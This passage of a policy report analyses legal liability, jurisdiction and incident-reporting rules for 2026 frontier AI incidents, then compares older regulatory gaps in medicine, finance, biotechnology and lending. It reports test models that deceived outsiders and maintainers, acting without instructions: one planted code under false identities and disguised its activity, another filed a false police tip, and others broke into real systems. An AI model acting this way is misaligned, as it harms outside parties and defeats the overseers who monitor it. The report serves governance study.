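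The US Act also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim who wanted to argue that a developer had built an unsafe agent would have to sue under other law.

### Which country has jurisdiction

AISI is British, and Anthropic and GitHub are American. Suppose the software's maintainer had lived in Germany and accepted the code, and the code had then damaged computers there and in the United States.

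All three countries could claim the case. British law applies if the accused was in the country at the time, even if the target was abroad. The US Act covers computers that affect American commerce, and in *United States v. Ivanov* (2001) a federal court let prosecutors try a man who had hacked a Connecticut company from Russia. German law extends to crimes whose results occur in Germany. The Budapest Convention asks countries with competing claims to consult one another where appropriate, but it doesn't rank the claims. Each country may expect another to take the case, as in the regulatory commons that Buzbee described, and this is a greater danger than a lack of authority.

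A civil claim would be harder, because AISI is part of the British government and foreign governments are largely immune from suit in American courts. An exception covers some injuries and property damage in the United States, but courts have read it narrowly. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American in Maryland accused Ethiopia's government of infecting a home computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, partly because the government had planned and launched the alleged spying from abroad. The maintainer's users could sue in Britain, where a 1947 statute allows negligence claims against the government. They could also sue Anthropic in California, but they would have to show that Anthropic, not just AISI, was at fault.

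The obstacles in the police case were the lack of intent and damage, not jurisdiction. The operator was in California and the website belonged to a police department in Pennsylvania, but Pennsylvania courts can generally hear claims against a party outside the state that causes harm there.

### Whether ordinary agency and negligence law is enough

Many lawyers think that courts can handle AI agents with existing rules. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, that courts should stop looking for a mental state that AI programs lack. Courts should instead apply objective standards to the people and companies that design and use the programs, asking whether they acted reasonably. The law already holds employers liable for many of their employees' mistakes. It has also long held the owner of a dog known to bite responsible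 if it bites again, regardless of the dog's intent.

Negligence law would fit the software case fairly well. A court would ask what a careful tester would have done, and AISI has since answered much of that question by tightening its controls on internet access and starting to introduce live monitoring and more checks on whether tasks are solvable. AISI pointed out that its settings were common practice among testers, but that is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the owners liable even though most tugs carried no radio, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

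Courts can also look at official guidance, even when it is voluntary. On October 16, the federal bodies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance recommends limiting agents to an approved list of network destinations where possible, giving them clear instructions about what is out of bounds, and building a way to shut them down quickly. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments in which developers test models. The guidance came after the July incidents, so it would count for more in a future case than in a case about either of them.

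Other scholars doubt that old rules will be enough. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds that AI agents raise familiar problems of agency law, such as how much discretion to give someone whose work is hard to check. But Kolt questions whether the usual remedies, including monitoring and incentives, will work on systems that act at great speed and make decisions people can't interpret. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, goes further, arguing that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights, and that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law.

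A more basic limit in the July cases is that negligence claims require damage. A maintainer who spent 40 hours checking a project for hidden code might recover nothing, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. Philadelphia's police lost little more than the time it took to look up the tip. Liability for such cases gives an operator almost no reason to prevent the next one, which might be worse.

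Courts can divide blame among a developer, a tester and a partner that set up a test badly, but only if the victim knows that an AI model was involved. The police had the false tip in their records but did not know that a model had written it. In such cases, negligence law depends on the operator disclosing the model's involvement.

### Who had to report the incidents

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from the less formal exchange of safety knowledge. Most laws that require reporting define an incident, specify who must report it, and set a deadline.

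California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury results;
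- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The software case doesn't fit the first three, because nobody was hurt. The fourth seems closer, since the model created false identities and altered its earlier activity to look harmless, but the law's literal wording covers only deception of the developer, which was Anthropic. The model was deceiving a maintainer and the public, and the monitoring it might have escaped belonged to AISI.

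The police tip deceived an outsider too, and nobody was hurt. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and may have taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold for a frontier model. SB 53 encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but its definition closely follows California's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was broader and included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the behavior gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment removed that test, which the software case might have met.

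In the EU, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report a "serious incident" to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Act defines this as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice gives its signatories two to 15 days to report, depending on the harm. An attack that a maintainer blocked or a tip that ended up as spam probably doesn't qualify.

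Cyber-incident rules mostly require the victim to report. CISA's final rule under the US law on incident reporting for critical infrastructure was still pending in late September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). US securities rules require listed companies to disclose cyber incidents within four business days of deciding that they are material, but these rules concern threats to the company's own systems and information.

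| Rule | Who reports, to whom and when | Software project | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | No report owed: no injury, and no deception of Anthropic | No report owed, for the same reasons; the model may also be too small |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer to the new state office, within 72 hours | Not yet in force; probably no report even if it were | Not yet in force; no report even if it were |
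| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office, without undue delay | Probably no report owed: no serious harm | No report owed |
| EU NIS2 directive | Affected organization to a national authority, with a first warning within 24 hours | Probably no report owed: the attack failed | No report owed |
| US incident reporting act | Victim in a critical sector to CISA, within 72 hours | Not yet in force; probably no report even if it were | Not yet in force; no report even if it were |
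| Federal key practices | Organization training or testing agents to affected parties and government | Voluntary report | Voluntary report, if the action counts as significant |

AISI had no duty under the frontier laws, because it neither develops nor sells the model. Both organizations disclosed what had happened anyway.

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference to the police. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines both start when a developer learns of an incident, and Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the tip. If a 72-hour rule had covered the incident, the company would have missed the deadline by at least four days. Even then, any report required by California or New York would have gone to a state office, since neither state's law requires a developer to notify the victim.

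A definition based on warning signs instead of damage would have covered at least the software case. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a formal argument for why each model is safe and report within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If Anthropic's argument for Mythos 5 had claimed that the model would not attack outsiders without instructions, AISI's findings would have qualified as such an event.

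### Washington's new demands

The federal guidance of October 16 similarly defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. The limits can be implicit, and the incident doesn't have to affect an outsider. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Hoefer explains that existing cyber rules don't serve this purpose because a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident.

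The software case meets this definition even though AISI never told the model to leave strangers alone. The police case is less certain because the model's job was to carry out tasks on real web pages, and officials have not yet written the severity scores that would help decide whether one false tip is "significant".

The guidance recommends telling affected parties, the government and the public, but nobody has to follow it. A week earlier, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials, had responded to Anthropic's disclosures by announcing that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

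The statement didn't cite a statute either. It referred to a memorandum that the leading companies had signed with the administration in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the memorandum as voluntary. The June export order suggests that a company might comply with a doubtful demand anyway. But without a definition or a deadline, a company that reported late could reasonably argue that it had broken no rule.

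The task force has since put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. On November 12 it also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

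### What incident reports can show

An incident report can show that a behavior is possible outside a laboratory. Before July, AISI regarded this kind of goal-directed deception as largely theoretical. Reports can also reveal recurring causes. In the software case and the four break-ins, the models had internet access, their usual cyber safeguards were off, and nobody stopped them in time. Testers can address these causes without knowing how common such incidents are.

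Reports of these incidents are much less useful for estimating how common they are. AISI published unusually good figures, 21 percent for Mythos 5 and 3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they come from one difficult exercise with some faulty instructions. The attempts also weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The figures therefore can't be applied to a model helping an office worker with a spreadsheet.

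Most companies don't publish such figures, and what the public hears depends on how hard each company looks for incidents. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents, and one finds eight while the other finds two. If both disclose everything they find, the company that looked less carefully will appear four times as safe.

Anthropic's searches of its own records show that finding incidents depends on how thoroughly a company looks. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company began searching after OpenAI disclosed an incident. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. It missed a fourth, from January, because it hadn't realized that the tests in that set of records had internet access. Staff found it in August while collecting material requested by METR, the outside evaluator.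 Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

Using Claude to check Claude's behavior makes a search of that size practical, but the search could miss problems if the reviewing model shares the failings of the model under review. Anthropic also judged for itself which cases were serious. It described the October cases as having "minimal real-world impact", which is consistent with what the police and the State Department reported. Outsiders can't check the cases in which Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations, although it had a good reason to withhold them, since naming the organizations might have exposed weaknesses in their systems.

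Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. Hoefer observes that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. The Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such a limit might produce more reports, but it wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits.

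Not every case becomes public through the company responsible. In September, AISI listed four recent sets of incidents in which models had attacked real systems during tests. It cited accounts by the organizations that ran the tests for three of them, and a press report for the fourth, which involved a Meta model. Anthropic's long record of disclosures therefore doesn't show whether its models behave better or worse than Meta's.

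Controlled experiments allow fairer comparisons because the same tester puts every model through the same scenarios. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a second AI system simulated the outside world, so the model's actions could not reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI's filters were off, so the results show what the model attempts, not how often an attack would get through in normal use.

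## Gaps between regulators in medicine, finance, biotechnology and lending

The AI incidents of 2026 are too recent to show what happens to a gap between regulators after people find it, but older fields have longer records. In four of the five cases below, a risk fell between two or more regulators. In the fifth, a federal agency removed one of two overlapping layers of law, and economists measured the effects.

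### A pharmacy that worked like a factory

In September 2012, doctors in Tennessee found fungal meningitis in several patients who had received steroid injections near the spine. The New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, had made the drug and shipped 17,676 doses from the suspect lots to customers in 23 states. According to the Justice Department's *Former Owner of Defunct New England Compounding Center Resentenced*, doctors diagnosed infections in 753 patients, and more than 100 died.

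Compounding means mixing a drug for a particular patient, such as a liquid version for someone who can't swallow pills. State boards oversee pharmacies, and the FDA oversees drug manufacturers. GAO's *Drug Compounding* (2013) found no agreement on who was responsible for overseeing pharmacies that made large batches without prescriptions and sold them across state lines. Congress had tried to settle this in 1997, but the law's advertising restrictions violated the right to free speech, and courts disagreed about whether the rest of the law still applied. The FDA therefore followed one standard in nine western states, another in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and a mixture of the two elsewhere.

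Some pharmacies escaped both state regulators and the FDA. They registered with the FDA as manufacturers, but registration alone did not make them subject to its manufacturing standards. States saw the registration and assumed the FDA was supervising the pharmacies. The FDA didn't inspect them as manufacturers because they made no FDA-approved drugs. They could still advertise themselves as "FDA-registered", which some buyers may have mistaken for approval.

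In July 2002, ten years before the outbreak, two patients in New York developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of the same steroid from the same Massachusetts pharmacy, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012). In February 2003, FDA and state officials met to discuss whether the company was a manufacturer or a compounder. They decided that the evidence pointed to a compounder and that the state was in a better position to act. The FDA's investigator and her supervisor wanted production to stop until the company could make its products reliably, and wanted the FDA to go to court if the state wouldn't act. Instead, the company received a few reprimands and an FDA warning letter, and entered a consent agreement with the state in 2006.

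This was partly weak enforcement. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg told a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, published as *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2015), that the agency "should have more aggressively applied existing authorities". After the outbreak, the FDA inspected more than 55 compounding pharmacies without any change in the law. Internal messages from 2011 show that it had suspended routine inspections of compounders until it finished new guidance, though Hamburg said it still responded to specific problems.

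The unclear law nevertheless made it harder for the FDA to act. From 2002 to 2012 the agency needed 25 inspection warrants across all the products it regulates, and 11 of them were for compounders that had refused access. The owner of the Massachusetts pharmacy had challenged the agency's authority on the second day of its first inspection.

In November 2013, Congress passed a law that confirmed the 1997 conditions nationwide and created a category called outsourcing facilities, as Markwordt (2026) explains in *Compounding 101*, an FDA presentation. These facilities can make sterile drugs in bulk without prescriptions, but they must register with the FDA, accept its inspections and meet manufacturing standards. Registration is voluntary, and 96 facilities had registered by June 2026. A pharmacy that makes drugs in bulk without registering loses its exemption from the rules for new drugs.

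The repair left some gaps. Doctors can also compound drugs, and Markwordt says that generally no regulator routinely oversees those who do. GAO's *Drug Compounding* (2016) found that fewer than 20 percent of states had rules for compounding by people other than pharmacists, and that only one collected data on the volume of compounded drugs. The boundary between compounding and manufacturing is also still disputed. Orrick's *FDA Moves to Shut the Door on Large-Scale Compounding of GLP-1 Drugs* (2026) reports an FDA proposal that would generally stop outsourcing facilities from making popular weight-loss drugs from bulk ingredients unless there is a shortage.

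### AIG and the regulator of a small savings bank

American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with $1 trillion in assets. One of its units sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to cover other companies' losses on mortgage investments. The contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the investments lost value or AIG's credit rating fell. By the end of 2005 the unit had $80 billion of these obligations. In September 2008 AIG couldn't meet the demands for cash, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion.

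A swap worked much like insurance, but the deregulation of derivatives had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing it. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, blamed that deregulation and AIG's poor risk management. The commission also faulted AIG for choosing a weak federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision.

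That office supervised savings banks and the companies that owned them. AIG came under its supervision by opening a savings bank in 2000. *Statement of Michael E. Finn regarding American International Group* (Finn, 2010) gives the office's account. The savings bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a tenth of 1 percent of the group's total, and no dealings with the unit that sold swaps. The law gave the office power over parent companies mainly to protect their savings banks and depositors. The office therefore had to consider whether AIG might harm its savings bank, but no regulator had a duty to assess the risk to the whole financial system.

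The office could still examine the whole group and did so every year. LAist reports that when senators said they had assumed AIG had no such regulator, the office's acting head, Scott Polakoff, replied, "I'm the one." ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?* reports that an official who had run the responsible team admitted to reporters that it had "missed the impact" of the cash demands. In August 2008, the office told the New York Fed that it was generally comfortable with AIG's access to cash. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that the New York Fed disagreed, but the Fed didn't supervise AIG. The rescue came a few weeks later.

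Members of the commission disagreed about how much this case explains. Peter Wallison, who dissented from its report, called AIG an outlier and the only company known to have failed because of such swaps, according to ThinkAdvisor (2011). *Dissenting Statement* (Hennessey, 2011) rejects too little government as a general explanation but agrees that ineffective regulation and supervision contributed to AIG's failure.

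Some of AIG's trouble also arose in businesses that regulators oversaw. Its insurance companies lent securities and put much of the cash they received into mortgage investments, which then lost value. Finn says that the insurers' regulators had approved the agreements behind this program.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put most swaps under two market regulators, abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and moved its supervision of parent companies to the Federal Reserve. It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal and state regulators that looks for risks to the financial system as a whole.

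### Crypto-assets that nobody supervises on the spot market

In October 2022 the council identified a new gap in the regulation of crypto-assets that aren't securities. It concerned their spot markets, where people buy assets for immediate delivery. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as company shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts for later delivery. The CFTC can pursue fraud on the spot markets for these crypto-assets, but it has no general power to write rules for the exchanges.

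Mayer Brown (2022) lists two other concerns from the council's report. Crypto companies faced no consistent set of rules, so they could arrange their business to suit the most lenient regulator, and some trading platforms wanted to serve the public directly without the usual brokers. The council asked Congress to give regulators explicit power over the spot market.

The size of the gap depended on how many crypto-assets were securities. Davis Polk's *FSOC Report on Digital Asset Financial Stability Risks and Regulation* criticizes the council for passing over this question. The SEC's leaders said that almost all crypto-assets other than Bitcoin were securities, but many people in the market disagreed. If the SEC was right, it already had authority over most of the market, and the main problem was enforcement.

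The collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens in May 2022 led to several bankruptcies and losses for hundreds of thousands of people in dozens of countries, according to Forkast. A month after the council's report, the exchange FTX failed with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. LedgerX, a small American subsidiary of FTX that the CFTC supervised, had kept its customers' money separate and stayed out of the bankruptcy.

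That contrast suggests that supervision helps, but FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas, where American rules might not have applied. Its managers also committed fraud, which was already illegal. The damage was mostly limited to crypto investors. National Law Review's *FSOC Annual Report Discusses Digital Assets* says that the Financial Stability Oversight Council found no notable effects on the traditional financial system and attributed this partly to existing regulation and the market's limited size.

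The council can recommend a law but can't pass one, and four years after it described the gap, Congress has not closed it. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act would establish the first federal rules for the whole crypto sector, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). On September 15, 2026, a Senate motion to move toward debating the bill failed, with 49 votes in favor and 50 against; it needed 60. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) reports that supporters were still pressing for the bill in November.

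### Gene-edited plants and a trigger based on pests

The US Department of Agriculture regulates some genetically engineered plants through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Under rules from 1987, coverage usually depended on whether the developer had used a plant pest or its DNA to engineer the plant. The rules covered most early engineered crops because scientists often inserted genes with a soil bacterium that causes tumors in plants.

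Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without leaving any pest DNA behind. APHIS's plant-pest rules also covered mushrooms, but in 2016 the agency decided that they didn't apply to one that a Pennsylvania scientist had edited to brown more slowly. The EPA reviews plants engineered to produce pesticides, but the mushroom didn't produce any. The FDA's consultations with developers of new foods are voluntary. The mushroom could therefore be sold without any agency's approval.

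A new rule followed in 2020 after nearly 15 years of proposals, according to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025). It closed one gap because it could cover an engineered plant even if the developer had used no pest. But it turned another gap into a deliberate exemption for plants with changes that conventional breeding could also produce (Beveridge & Diamond, *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*).

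The argument for the exemption was reasonable. Breeders can release a new variety without any such review, and an edited plant with the same change may be no riskier. But farming and environmental groups sued, saying the department had effectively abandoned oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024).

The government spent 15 years replacing the pest-based trigger, but a federal judge struck down the new rule on December 2, 2024, within five years of its adoption. By then APHIS had exempted at least 99 plants, according to ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024). The court faulted the agency for its breeding exemptions and for leaving its power over noxious weeds out of the rule. APHIS (2024) confirmed that its earlier decisions would remain valid. It returned to the old rules for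 new plants, and in June 2025 it changed the published regulations to match, as National Law Review reports.

The exempt plants are not known to have harmed anyone, so the case shows how a trigger can become outdated, but not that the resulting gap did any damage.

### State lending laws and the national banks

In the early 2000s many states restricted predatory mortgages, which burden borrowers with unfair terms. The laws often targeted prepayment penalties, which are fees for paying off a loan early that can trap a borrower in a bad one. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ruled that these state laws didn't apply to those banks. Independent mortgage companies still had to comply. The OCC kept some protections, including a ban on lending based mainly on the value of the house without considering the borrower's ability to repay.

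This gave economists a comparison that the other cases lack. The ruling changed little for national banks in states without special lending laws. If, for example, the share of national banks' loans with prepayment penalties rose from 10 to 18 percent in states with such laws and from 10 to 13 percent in the others, the common rise of 3 points could reflect the housing boom, and the remaining 5 points would be the estimated effect of the ruling. The method assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have changed at the same pace.

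Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019) made this kind of comparison in *Partial deregulation and competition* and found that national banks in states with lending laws made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties after the ruling. Where national banks had a larger share of the market, competitors that still had to follow state law offered more loans with risky features it didn't restrict, such as postponed repayment of the amount borrowed. These competitors used low introductory rates to attract borrowers.

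Defaults also rose among lenders that the ruling exempted. National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds* reports on an analysis of 2.5 million mortgages, in which these lenders' fixed-rate refinancing loans made in 2004 were 41 percent more likely to default than earlier ones, and their fixed-rate loans for buying a home were 7 percent more likely. A worsening housing market may have caused part of the increase. But *Preemption Effect* (2010) found that for refinancing, the increase was often larger among exempt lenders than among independent mortgage companies still subject to strong state laws. It concludes that the state laws had protected consumers even during the subprime boom.

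The protection also limited lending. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, estimated that the OCC's ruling raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006. They linked the extra credit to faster growth in house prices and 2.2 percent more employment in businesses that serve local customers. A sharp decline followed. The extra credit reduced late payments during the boom and increased them in the bust, so someone who judged the ruling in 2006 might have called it a success.

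The OCC's own early study, *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen, 2004), examined bank share prices and found little evidence that the ruling would put state banks at a serious disadvantage. Share prices reflect what investors expect for banks, so the study did not measure what happens to borrowers.

Dodd-Frank later limited the OCC's power to override state consumer laws. It also required mortgage lenders nationwide to check that borrowers could repay.

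### What the cases have in common

| Case | Main regulators | What fell between them or lost a layer | Harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounded injections | FDA and state pharmacy boards | Bulk production by pharmacies | More than 100 deaths | 2013 law; registration is optional |
| AIG | Office of Thrift Supervision and state insurance regulators | The swaps' danger to the wider financial system | A financial rescue that began with $85 billion | 2010 law |
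| Crypto spot market | SEC and CFTC | Trading in assets that aren't securities | Large investor losses, partly from fraud | None yet |
| Gene-edited plants | Department of Agriculture, EPA and FDA | Plants made without pest DNA | None known | 2020 rule, which a court struck down in 2024 |
| State lending laws | OCC and the states | State limits on national banks' mortgages | Riskier loans and more defaults | 2010 law |

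The plants are the clearest example of an outdated trigger. Use of a plant pest was a convenient test while most developers used the same bacterium, and training compute could become outdated in the same way. The other cases are less clear examples. Hamburg said that large compounders had outgrown the legal framework, and AIG's supervision depended on its ownership of a tiny bank. In lending, the state laws worked as intended until a federal agency stopped them from applying.

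Companies chose their regulator most clearly in finance. JPMorgan Chase's main bank switched from a state to a national charter in 2004, and the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. A company can have several reasons for switching, but the option gives a regulator funded by fees from the companies it supervises a reason not to be too strict. An AI developer can't choose its regulator as directly, but it can influence which rules apply by keeping a model off the European market or, if it is small, by staying below the states' revenue threshold.

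Disputed authority helps explain why regulators moved slowly on compounding and crypto, but it doesn't explain every failure. AIG's regulator accepted that it was responsible and still misjudged the swaps. APHIS had a power over weeds that it left out of its rule. Doubts about its authority also didn't slow the Commerce Department when it issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

Lawmakers usually closed these gaps only after large-scale harm. Markwordt lists five earlier incidents, from 2001 to 2011, in which 19 people died after receiving compounded drugs. In 2003, GAO told Congress about concerns over compounding. Congress did not pass the new law until 14 months after the much larger outbreak of 2012. It passed Dodd-Frank 22 months after AIG's rescue. Large crypto losses have not led to a law on the spot market, perhaps because they did little damage to people who owned no crypto.

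### How frontier AI differs

Late fixes help less with AI models whose weights have been published, because people can copy the weights and nobody can recall them. The Massachusetts pharmacy, by contrast, recalled the suspect lots eight days after Tennessee confirmed the first case, and its records showed which clinics had bought them. More than 14,000 people had already received injections, but hospitals could throw away the remaining vials. A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed.

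The fastest repair among these cases took 14 months, while the best open models recently trailed closed ones by about three to seven months. If Congress took 14 months to respond to a dangerous new ability in a closed model, people could probably download an equally capable open model before the law passed.

Regulators should find frontier developers harder to overlook because there are few of them. In 2013 about 7,500 American pharmacies specialized in compounding, and the FDA said it didn't know who most of the compounders were. The people who modify open models, sell synthetic DNA or develop biological models far outnumber frontier developers, so regulators could lose track of them in the same way.

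Contaminated drugs also leave physical evidence. Inspectors saw dark specks in 83 of 321 vials from one lot, and a laboratory found microbes in all 50 vials it tested. The first six patients had received the same injection at the same clinic, which pointed investigators to the cause. An attack planned with a downloaded model may leave no such evidence. One advantage with AI is that every copy of a set of weights is identical, so testers who find a flaw in one copy know that the others have it.

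The people involved in AI may also behave differently from those in the older cases. The pharmacies, banks and plant developers wanted to stay in business, so the threat of losing a license could influence them. Many of the worst fears about AI concern criminals or hostile governments, whom such a threat would hardly affect. The older cases are therefore a better guide to how AI developers and suppliers respond to rules than to how attackers do.

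### The bias in choosing known failures

Four of these cases are well known because somebody had already found a gap, and official inquiries seldom investigate things that went well. If there were 200 vague boundaries between regulators and disasters happened at four of them, a person who studied only the disasters would find a vague boundary every time, although only 2 percent of the boundaries had led to a disaster. Inquiries also benefit from hindsight. The 2002 complaints about the Massachusetts pharmacy look like obvious warnings now, but the FDA and the states received complaints about many other pharmacies that never caused an outbreak.

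The bias can also work in the other direction, since a gap that does scattered or hidden damage may never lead to an inquiry. And closing a gap doesn't guarantee safety. The Office of Thrift Supervision directly oversaw Washington Mutual, a savings bank, and had a clear duty to keep it sound, but the bank failed nine days after AIG's rescue.

The lending research is less vulnerable to this bias because it compares lenders that lost a layer of regulation with similar lenders that didn't. It is the best evidence among the five cases that overlapping regulation can protect people. But both layers covered the terms of a mortgage, so the result doesn't show that adding another regime would help where each regime checks something different.

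For frontier AI, it applies best to the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU, which regulate the same developers. If a weaker federal rule overrode the state laws, the 2004 ruling would be the closest precedent. Early results could look good, as they did in lending, where late payments fell for two years before rising.

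## Proposed ways to close the gaps

Congress closed most of the older gaps by passing a new law after a disaster. People who want to act before one happens with frontier AI disagree about where to start. Some would fix existing laws, while others want a new statute or a license requirement for access to the best models. Others would focus on defending likely targets or getting existing agencies to work together. Many people support more than one approach.

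### Repairing existing law

The Trump administration mostly prefers to use existing laws and regulators. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), its policy framework for AI relies on existing agencies and industry standards "rather than a new federal regime". The June 2026 executive order took the same approach to crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime under three existing statutes, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

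Legislators would then close specific gaps. California, for example, could define what counts as the "extensive" internal use that triggers a risk review, or broaden its definition of a reportable incident. A broader definition might have covered a serious case in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

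The main drawback is that someone has to find each gap first, and each legislature can fix only its own law. Defenders reply that a small fix is easier to pass than a comprehensive statute and draws on regulators' experience. This argument is strong for medical chatbots, since medical regulators already exist, but weak for genome models, which no agency supervises.

The industry might also supervise itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let developers set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but needs government collaboration. Such a body would normally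 bind only its members, so a foreign company that publishes open weights could ignore it.

### A statute with a power to block

Belfield (2024) sets out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* how a frontier statute might grow stricter as models become more capable. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval before starting, as rocket operators do before a launch. Security rules would tighten too. Belfield wrote that no developer then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

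To detect secret training runs, auditors could send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centers. A chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported run. Auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

In the last step, independent testers would examine each high-risk model, and a regulator could refuse to authorize its release until the developer added safeguards or retrained it. None of the American state laws gives officials this power. The EU's AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval to release one.

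Critics could object that such a system would cause delays and give officials power over a handful of companies. Belfield replies that only five to ten companies matter, each trains a frontier model once or twice a year, and compliance would cost little compared with training. The proposal also depends on training compute remaining a good guide to capability. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, broke that connection. The techniques for getting around compute thresholds suggest that the connection has already begun to weaken.

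### Federal preemption of state laws

If Congress passes a frontier AI statute, it will have to decide whether to override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. President Trump's earlier executive orders on AI asserted federal preemption, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but a president can't repeal a state statute by order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to.

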